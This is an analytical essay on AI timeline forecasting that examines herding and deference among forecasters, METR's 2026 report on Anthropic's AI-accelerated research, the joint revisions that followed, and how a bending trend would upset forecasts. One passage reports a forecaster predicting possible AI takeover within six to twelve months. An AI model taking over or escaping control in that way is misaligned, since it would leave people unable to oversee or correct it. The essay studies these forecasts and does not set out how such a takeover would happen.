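Suppose the consensus date for a milestone is 2032 and a forecaster says 2030. If 2030 is the forecaster's honest median, the milestone is as likely to come before 2030 as after it. If the forecaster really believed 2028 and moved towards the crowd, it will come before 2030 more than half the time. A forecaster who believed 2031 and exaggerated will see it come after 2030 more than half the time. For dates, the test can be written as an overshoot rate:

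overshoot rate = ½ · [P(forecast later than outcome, if later than consensus) + P(forecast earlier than outcome, if earlier than consensus)]

Honest forecasts give 50%. A lower rate indicates herding and a higher one exaggeration.

Averaging the two halves protects the test from shared surprises. If a chip shortage delays everything, forecasts earlier than the consensus will overshoot more often, perhaps 70% of the time, and later ones less often, perhaps 30%. The average is still 50%. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, the test is also robust to correlated information and to news arriving between forecasts.

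The evidence suggests that stock analysts' forecasts were too far apart, even though people in the profession had long suspected each other of herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen count Bernhardt and colleagues' work among the studies that support their own contest model, in which forecasters exaggerate.

Running the test on AI forecasters would require the date of each forecast, the consensus the forecaster could see at that moment and an outcome. Outcomes are scarce. If the true overshoot rate were 40%, it would take almost 200 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But all forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive share one outcome, as do all forecasts of METR's longest horizon at the end of 2026. Fifty forecasts of either would supply much less evidence than fifty forecasts on separate questions.

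Short-run questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and new models are more promising, because hundreds of them could resolve within a few years. Metaculus would be a natural source, since its records let researchers compare forecasts made at different dates. But people who forecast next quarter's benchmark scores anonymously may have little reputation at stake, so even if they don't herd, forecasters who publish well-known timelines might.

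The test would also detect only Dan. Chloe reports her honest view after taking account of the crowd, and an honest view gives 50%. Ben's borrowed date also gives 50% if the person he trusts is honest. If all four had misread METR's trend in the same direction, the error would cancel out of the rate, just as the chip shortage did. A result of 50% would therefore rule out a lot of posturing, but it wouldn't show how many independent opinions there were.

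### Whom people defer to on AI timelines

In October 2022, Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state an AI timeline have worked it out for themselves. People might then be updating on each other's timelines as if they were independent opinions, when all of them came from the same ten or so people. Clarke thought this would probably lead to overconfidence and to groups of friends converging for no good reason.

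One reader replied with an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. A couple of those people had heard it from others they considered smart and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen people were largely repeating one opinion. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, so they were right to believe it. If they made a mistake, it was to think that a dozen people had independently confirmed it.

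Clarke's post invited readers to take a survey, and 91 users of two online forums did. They named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. Respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as any other answer. They next most often named Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who has long warned of the dangers of AI) and Holden Karnofsky (then of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). Metaculus and the surveys of AI academics ranked lower. The organisers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions, which put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together.

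This is decent evidence that readers' opinions were concentrated, but weak evidence of how concentrated they were. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed an opinion of their own because it sounds better than admitting they deferred to someone else. Others may have deferred to someone who was also deferring, which would make the true concentration higher than it looks.

The survey is also four years old and predates METR's chart. Cotra now works at METR, and Kokotajlo bases his dates partly on METR's data. Readers who still defer to them are therefore getting METR's trend line indirectly, perhaps without realising that both rely on it.

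People who publish forecasts also defer to one another. In August, Kokotajlo said he had chosen a slower growth rate for coding uplift partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believed growth was slower. Averaging Kokotajlo's predicted date with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

To prevent this, forecasters can report two numbers, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. In forming the independent impression, a forecaster may use other people's arguments but gives no weight to the mere fact that they hold an opinion. The all-things-considered view also accounts for what other people believe and how much the forecaster trusts them. It is usually the better guide to action, but independent impressions are better for averaging.

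Suppose three forecasters independently arrive at 2030, 2040 and 2040. The last two admire the first and move halfway to her date, so they report 2035. The reported dates average about 2033, while the original impressions average about 2037. The first forecaster's impression now has two thirds of the weight in the average instead of one third.

Some forecasters already state numbers close to their independent impressions for this reason. This is hard to do well because, as one reader of Clarke's post warned, people who hear a technical argument from someone they admire may think they are judging the argument when they are mostly trusting the person. They also seldom hear the counterarguments. For example, several forecasters expect superexponential growth because they were persuaded by the argument that ever-longer tasks will need fewer new skills. They may not know how much their trust in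 the person who made the argument influenced them.

### Shared offices and shared arguments

The forecasters have many chances to influence one another. METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with several AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project is one floor above, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in 2026. Mother Jones (2026) describes the nonprofits worried about extreme risks from AI as "a small world" and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. They and Kokotajlo were among the people who voiced alarm in the weeks around METR's November report on Anthropic. The advice to be open about deference also came from this circle. Kokotajlo commented on a draft of Clarke's post and suggested the survey, in which he ranked among the people others deferred to most.

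The ties extend to the companies whose models METR measures. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that some of its staff are socially close to people at those companies. One co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says that its staff held no Anthropic shares at the time and that it takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free computing credits. These connections matter more for the measurements than for the forecasts, since a METR estimate skewed in either direction would also mislead forecasters with no social ties to METR.

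All this is weak evidence of herding. People who work in the same building can copy each other's dates, but they can also explain their reasons, find each other's bugs and hear about new data sooner. In the cascade model, people can agree on a wrong answer because they see others' choices but not the reasons for them, and two forecasters who have lunch together can ask for those reasons more easily than most. Even a married couple who share a view may have reached it by debating the same report.

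To show herding, one would have to find a forecaster who had evidence for a different date and withheld it. The public record contains little sign of this. In the AI Futures Project's April revision, for instance, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates changed mainly because of stated changes in METR's series, and outsiders can run the model to check. That makes simple copying unlikely, but colleagues could still influence the model's settings in subtler ways. A forecaster who picks a doubling time of four months instead of five may be thinking partly of what colleagues would find reasonable.

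METR's researchers are heavily exposed to each other's opinions and know the data very well. But in the article that The Indian Express carried, their estimates of the probability of an intelligence explosion beginning in 2026 ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

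## Whether AI forecasters have missed and revised together

If forecasters rely on the same sources, their forecasts should tend to err in the same direction, and a change in one source should change many forecasts at once. Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic that led several well-known forecasters to change their views within days.

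### Misses in both directions

In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests. According to the institute's later scoring, the experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. METR's chart didn't exist at the time of these forecasts, so two groups can err in the same direction without sharing that trend line.

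The institute's superforecasters probably underestimated progress again in 2026. They had just forecast that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be three to four hours when, in May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate already close to that range.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that AI had progressed more slowly than they expected.

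In January, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she had decided that was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five. At the pace she had started from, that increase should have taken more than seven months. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the estimate was so uncertain. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She guessed that by the end of the year the true horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

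Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would remain a meaningful unit. A team can usefully split up a month-long project but not a one-hour debugging job. If most very long tasks are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. But to the extent it does, everyone who forecasts in time horizons will underestimate what AI can do with very long projects.

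Her March guess may turn out too high. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's November tasks was about one working week (40 hours), which matched her 80th percentile forecast from January. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time, but less than two months of the year remained. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is only approximate.

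| Forecast | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters, 2022: test results by 2025 | Better than forecast | Expected too little |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025: progress in 2025 | Slower than forecast | Expected too much |
| Cotra, January 2026: 50% horizon of 24 hours by year-end | About 40 hours in November | Expected too little |
| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours by year-end | About 40 hours in November | Probably expected too much |
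| Superforecasters, May 2026: 80% horizon of three to four hours by year-end | Close to that in May | Probably expected too little |

The entries in the last column differ, so these forecasters did not all share one error. The contrast is clearest for 2025, when the tournament's participants had expected too little and Kokotajlo's team too much. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would probably have cancelled some of the error.

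The table counts against the idea that AI forecasters as a whole are reliably too early or reliably too late, but it is weak evidence on anything more specific. Five forecasts are far too few to estimate a correlation, two of them come from the same person, and the signs of their errors don't show how large the misses were. Errors in forecasts of different quantities can also have opposite signs for reasons unrelated to whether the forecasters are independent.

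### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November report is a better test, because many forecasters reacted to the same evidence at the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

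METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that most, but not all, of the staff on the project held this view.

The main public evidence is the faster growth of the AECI, which METR put at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate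 its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The 1.9 also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees could use it. It relied on Anthropic's records and didn't ask to try the models itself. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR said its figure was higher because it had added new unreleased models, according to Infobae.

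The unreleased models also make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Suppose a milestone is 30 index points away and the index normally rises 15 points a year, so it is two years off. A one-time jump worth six months of progress would cut that to 18 months, and a doubling of the pace would cut it to 12. A milestone 60 points away would be 42 months off after the jump and 24 months off after the doubling. The more distant the milestone, the more a forecast depends on whether the pace has changed, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for evidence of that.

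METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't follow how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and other material from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

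Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement offers some support because he knows the redacted evidence, but it isn't a separate measurement, since METR's data came from his company.

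METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

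### What outsiders knew before November

Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

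METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Forecasters who relied on the public version in August would all have erred in the same direction, by assuming too little acceleration. The error came from how the company described its own data, and forecasters couldn't have found it by reading more carefully.

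Other public clues included Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) worked out what this implied for a researcher's total output, which need not rise as much because coding is only part of the job. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implied that total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

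Even if Kwa was right, doubling the researchers' output wouldn't double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the relation between the two. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

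The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

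Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the speedup would take perhaps ten times as much labour today, equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast.

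The same arithmetic shows that Greenblatt could have accepted Kwa's lower bound and kept his forecast. Doubling labour multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 1.4, which multiplies the overall pace by only 1.2 to 1.3. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Who revised, and by how much

The AI Futures Project made the largest documented changes. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, able to automate AI research fully, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been around 2030, and in August Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the group's largest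 single reason for the changes.

They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive they had. This estimated speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. If METR is right, the forecasters who overestimated progress for 2025 also underestimated it for late 2026.

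METR's total was about two, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. Other totals that METR considered possible or reported give quite different results:

| Total acceleration | AI's part, if AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's lower figure) | 1.2 |
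| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 |
| 2 (METR's central figure) | 1.7 |
| 3 (METR's upper figure) | 2.4 |

If the total were 1.4, AI's part would be at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, leaving little to explain. If the total is two but AI accounts for only half of it, AI's part is again 1.4. The surprise that moved the AI Futures Project therefore depends on both of METR's numbers, and the 80% is a guess based on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

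Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might be about to cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra thought it already had. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months.

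Mowshowitz himself changed his views little. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and worried that some people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He had already made his major revisions, and thought others should have made theirs months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. He thought nobody should have been surprised when METR got inside access and reported very fast progress, because people with inside information had been saying the same for some time.

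He has a point. A forecaster who had fully believed the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation, and had credited AI with 80% of it, would have put AI's part at about 1.5. Changing the total to 1.9 would have raised AI's part only to about 1.7, which hardly seems enough to bring a date forward by three years. The people who revised heavily had probably discounted Anthropic's own figures until METR endorsed them, or had never assigned so much of the acceleration to AI. Either way, they revised largely because of METR's judgment, including its judgment of evidence they couldn't see. Cotra works at METR, but she didn't take part in the project and hadn't read the unredacted report either.

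To that extent, the forecasters who revised were deferring to METR. This was reasonable, since METR had spent 11 weeks with the data and has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the company's progress. But if METR misread the redacted evidence, the forecasters who followed it can't notice the mistake.

### Six methods, mostly one company

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates. Two of the methods concern research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

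| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | Recent acceleration, chiefly METR's estimate |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Extending the growth of research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The recent speed-up; the December date also uses self-reported uplift |
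| Extending the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's published graph |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff surveys |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep speeding up AI research |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. The first two methods use METR's estimate directly, and the next two depend on Anthropic's account of its own research or on the same acceleration. Davidson's model gives a date only if it assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own software, which is disputed. None of the six starts from another company's measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

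We can still learn something from the methods about how much each piece of evidence matters. In most of the runs that the second method keeps, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher. The runs also allow for further automation, so their median is months earlier than a simple extension of the recent pace. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later again. They hadn't worked out why their model had been so far off, and described their analysis of that question as highly preliminary.

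The mid-2028 date is the latest in the table and doesn't depend on METR's estimate. It doesn't account for automation speeding up the growth of uplift, which would make it too late. It also relies on self-reported productivity, which might make it too early.

Todd's November forecast is a similar case. He extended Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027 and that this research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. He noted that other methods gave matching results. One of those methods, which produced the late-2027 date in the table, extends the same kind of data from the same company.

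Cotra found another apparent confirmation when her calculation gave a labour uplift of about ten, close to the roughly 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported from the newest internal model. The two numbers come from different kinds of evidence, since Cotra started from benchmark scores. But the staff figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR considered the results very weak evidence. Cotra's number is also very sensitive to the overall acceleration she starts from. If that was 1.4 instead of two, her method would require a labour uplift of only about threefold before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the match with the polls would mostly disappear.

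These forecasters also read one another's work. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, in a post published four days before Lifland and Kokotajlo's own. They had time to catch each other's mistakes and to settle on the same reading of METR's results.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

If AI research has sped up across the industry, other companies' data should show it. The best available comparison is OpenAI's November report on research acceleration. OpenAI has gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, only slightly more than the 14 that Epoch AI found for the best models from all companies. If OpenAI was previously gaining about 14 points a year, its progress has sped up by about 17%, far less than a doubling.

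The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks also doubled in seven months. This result comes from a different company and from real work instead of benchmarks, and it supports the view that AI is becoming much more useful to researchers. But it isn't evidence that improvement has sped up, because the agents may have been improving just as quickly before. Checking this would require comparable success rates from 2024 and 2025.

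The earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found in three of its four measures is better established. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the data best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate. Reasoning models began to appear in late 2024, so much of this acceleration falls within the earlier period that METR compared with Anthropic's last year. Epoch AI's finding therefore can't confirm that the pace doubled again after October 2025.

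Revenue is further removed from benchmarks. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would happen even if neither company's growth rate changed.

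Compute is another check, because companies have to make up for slow growth in one input with faster growth in others. METR had considered a large acceleration surprising in advance, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on compute. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably to double the pace. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, its result requires an enormous increase in effective research labour, which Cotra calculated. This could be a discovery about how useful AI has become, and anyone who believed the staff polls should lean towards that reading. It could also be a reason to suspect that the AECI exaggerates, especially for someone who already thought a tenfold uplift absurd.

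None of this contradicts METR. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, and its unreleased models don't appear on public indices. But the evidence that progress recently doubled in speed comes from Anthropic, while the evidence from elsewhere mostly shows that progress is fast.

### Why a joint revision can be good reasoning

When several forecasters move the same way in the same week, it's tempting to suspect herding. But people who respond correctly to the same evidence will also move together. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and another gives 35%. A report comes out that is six times as likely to appear if the milestone is that close as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds by six:

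- 15% is odds of 0.18, which become 1.06, or 51%.
- 35% is odds of 0.54, which become 3.2, or 76%.

AI forecasters who rely on the same trend lines revise their forecasts in the same direction on the same day, without having spoken to each other. A forecaster who didn't revise would be the one expected to explain why.

Some evidence suggests that the real forecasters reasoned roughly like this. In August, the AI Futures Project had published probabilities that gave less than a 4% chance, under Kokotajlo's settings, to an event that then apparently happened. A large revision is the normal response to that. Well before November, the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* had stated what kind of evidence would change its author's mind. The author thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time. Cotra's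 estimate is tenfold, so a forecaster who accepted it and shared the post's view would have to revise radically, whatever other forecasters did.

Mowshowitz's smaller revision is also consistent with forecasters responding to the evidence. Someone who already believed Anthropic's claims should learn less from METR's endorsement than someone who had doubted them. If everyone had been copying the crowd, forecasters who started from different views would have had less reason to revise by different amounts.

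The same example shows how much both forecasters depend on METR's result. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that it is uninformative, perhaps because the AECI is faulty. The first forecaster should then say about 40% instead of 51%, and the second about 64% instead of 76%. Few of the published reactions include a number for this chance, so readers can't tell how much each forecaster allowed for it. If Anthropic later corrected its scores and the acceleration vanished, both would have to return roughly to their starting estimates, again on the same day.

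A strong shared signal also makes a group look more certain than it was. Suppose two forecasters have medians of 2029 and 2031, and METR's report alone would suggest 2027. If each gives the report three quarters of the weight and the old median one quarter, their new medians are mid-2027 and the start of 2028, so the gap shrinks from two years to six months. But if a correct analysis of Anthropic's data would have suggested 2029, the report has made both new medians a year and a half too early. Putting most of the weight on one source brought the forecasters closer together and also left them more exposed to that source's errors.

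In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher were at least a year apart. In November, both expected it in 2027. They may well be right, but the smaller gap reflects how heavily they weighted the new evidence, and we can learn little from it about how good that evidence is.

McCandlish has said Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast the company is progressing. If that analysis matches METR's, readers will have a second interpretation of the same internal records. They could check whether the records themselves are misleading only with comparable data from OpenAI or Google, or by testing Anthropic's unreleased models.

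## What happens when a shared trend bends

After the November revisions, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were closer to agreement. But forecasters can agree on how fast a trend is growing and all be wrong about how long that rate will last. If several groups extend the same trend line and it bends, their dates will all be too early or all too late, and the spread between those dates won't indicate how large the errors will be.

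### Five forecasts and one bend

Suppose five groups forecast the same milestone, seven doublings of the time horizon away. Seven doublings is a factor of 128, which would take a horizon of 40 hours to about two and a half working years. The groups agree on the starting point and disagree only about the doubling time, which each group multiplies by seven to get a date. The last two columns show when the milestone would arrive if a group were right about the pace for the first 12 months and the growth rate then halved or doubled.

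| Doubling time (months) | Forecast (months from now) | Growth halves after month 12 | Growth doubles after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 24.5 | 37 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 44 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 31.5 | 51 | 22 |
| 5 | 35 | 58 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 72 | 27 |

The median forecast is 31.5 months. If the middle group is right about the present pace, the horizon will have doubled 2.7 times by month 12, with 4.3 doublings left. If the growth rate then halves, each remaining doubling will take nine months instead of 4.5, and the milestone will arrive in month 51, nine months after the latest of the five forecasts. If the growth rate doubles instead, the milestone will arrive in month 22, before the earliest forecast.

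The five forecasts span 17.5 months. That range measures only how much the groups disagree about the current doubling time, so it is a poor guide to the overall uncertainty. If all five had used a doubling time of 4.5 months, the range would have been zero and the milestone would still have arrived in month 51.

A slowdown causes a larger forecast error than an equally large speed-up. Halving the growth rate delays the milestone by 19.5 months, while doubling the rate brings it forward by only about ten. The error is smaller for nearer milestones. If the milestone were four doublings away and due in month 18, the same slowdown would delay it by just six months.

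Now give the slowdown a 30% chance. The date is then 31.5 months with probability 0.7 and 51 months with probability 0.3, which has a standard deviation of

19.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 9 months

The five forecasts have a standard deviation of about six months. If those differences are independent errors, averaging the five forecasts reduces this part of the error to 2.7 months, and averaging forecasts from a hundred such groups would reduce it to 0.6. Once the nine-month error from the possible break is included, the typical miss falls only from 9.3 months with five groups to 9.0 with a hundred. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to an error correlation of 0.69, so averaging any number of these groups reduces error no more than averaging about 1.5 independent ones.

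The possible slowdown also makes the forecasts about six months too early on average, because 0.3 × 19.5 is 5.9. Forecasters can correct for that by adding six months to their dates, but they can't reduce the standard deviation without finding out whether the break will happen.

A forecaster can take the risk of a break seriously and still publish a median that hardly reflects it. Suppose the middle group's uncertainty about the pace has a standard deviation of six months. Without a break, its median is 31.5 months and it is 90% confident of the milestone by month 39. Including a 30% chance of the slowdown moves the median only to about month 34, but it moves the 90% date to about month 56. So five similar medians could come from groups that ignored the possibility of a break or from groups that considered it carefully, and readers need the 90% dates to tell which.

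The 30% is an invented number. AI forecasters have lived through very few breaks, so nobody can say how often to expect one.

### How economists miss recessions

Recessions provide many more examples of a trend bending. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's economy shrank over a year, which happened in 153 cases. For each case, it compared the average private forecast with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast. A forecast of positive growth counts as a miss.

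| Forecast made in | Recessions missed by the private average | Recessions missed by the IMF | Private average too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 of 153 | 147 of 153 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 0.4 points |

In April of the year before a recession, forecasters typically expected growth of about 3%. In the 70 cases before the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the average private-sector forecast missed every recession at that stage. These figures are averages across many forecasters, so averaging did not remove the error.

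Consulting a second institution wouldn't have removed the error either. Across all years, the errors of private forecasters and the IMF had a correlation above 0.9. Two equally accurate sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide only as much information as about 1.05 independent ones.

Much of this record could be compatible with good forecasting, even though it looks like incompetence. Economies were in recession in only 12% of the years in the sample. If nobody can tell in advance which years those will be, the best single forecast to publish each April is positive growth, and it will be wrong in nearly every recession. In the 1,153 other years, the average private forecast at that stage wrongly predicted a recession only eight times. An AI forecaster who extends a trend with a 30% chance of bending is in the same position. The resulting date is a reasonable best guess, but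 it would be a mistake to treat it, or an average of many such dates, as precise.

Some evidence suggests that the economists could have done better. If forecasters use all the news as it arrives, one revision shouldn't predict the next. An and colleagues found that when the average private forecast moved by one point between October and April, it tended to move another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. For the IMF's forecasts, the figure was 0.21. Forecasters seem to have responded to news gradually. In recession years, though, they revised faster, and the statistical evidence of this delay disappeared.

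An and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the misses, without choosing between them. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late, models handle large swings badly or the shocks are unpredictable. They may lack the incentive, because wrongly announcing a recession hurts them more than correctly announcing one helps them. Or they may be too attached to their earlier views. Leaving out recessions linked to currency or debt crises gave similar results, so unforeseeable crises don't fully explain the misses. Forecasters also underestimated booms, and even in December of a boom year their figures were still about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues think this points somewhat towards missing information, because one would expect economists to do better at booms if they had only been afraid of announcing bad news.

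A column on the economics site VoxEU reports that the failure also appears in earlier periods and with a more precise, quarterly definition of a recession. Forecasters did little better even when they were given credit for calling a recession much later.

AI forecasters could also be slow to notice a bend. In the example, if growth halves, the actual horizon halves relative to the middle group's line every nine months. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which could easily hide a factor of two, and a correction to past data can create or remove an apparent bend of that size. Several models would have to fall short before anyone could be sure the trend had bent.

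### If compute grows more slowly

Forecasters have a specific reason to think METR's time-horizon trend might bend. Compute has grown alongside the time horizon, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending on compute indefinitely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what would happen to the trend if compute grew more slowly.

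Their model has two equations. The first relates the horizon to the resources behind an AI system:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon. The second equation says where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is how fast A improves. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ determines how much running more experiments helps. β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

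Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. It settles where the two grow at the same rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, while compute is growing this quickly, progress gets halfway to that rate within months. They then assume that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so C and E grow at the same rate as total research compute. If F is a power law, a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, e. Putting these together gives

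growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

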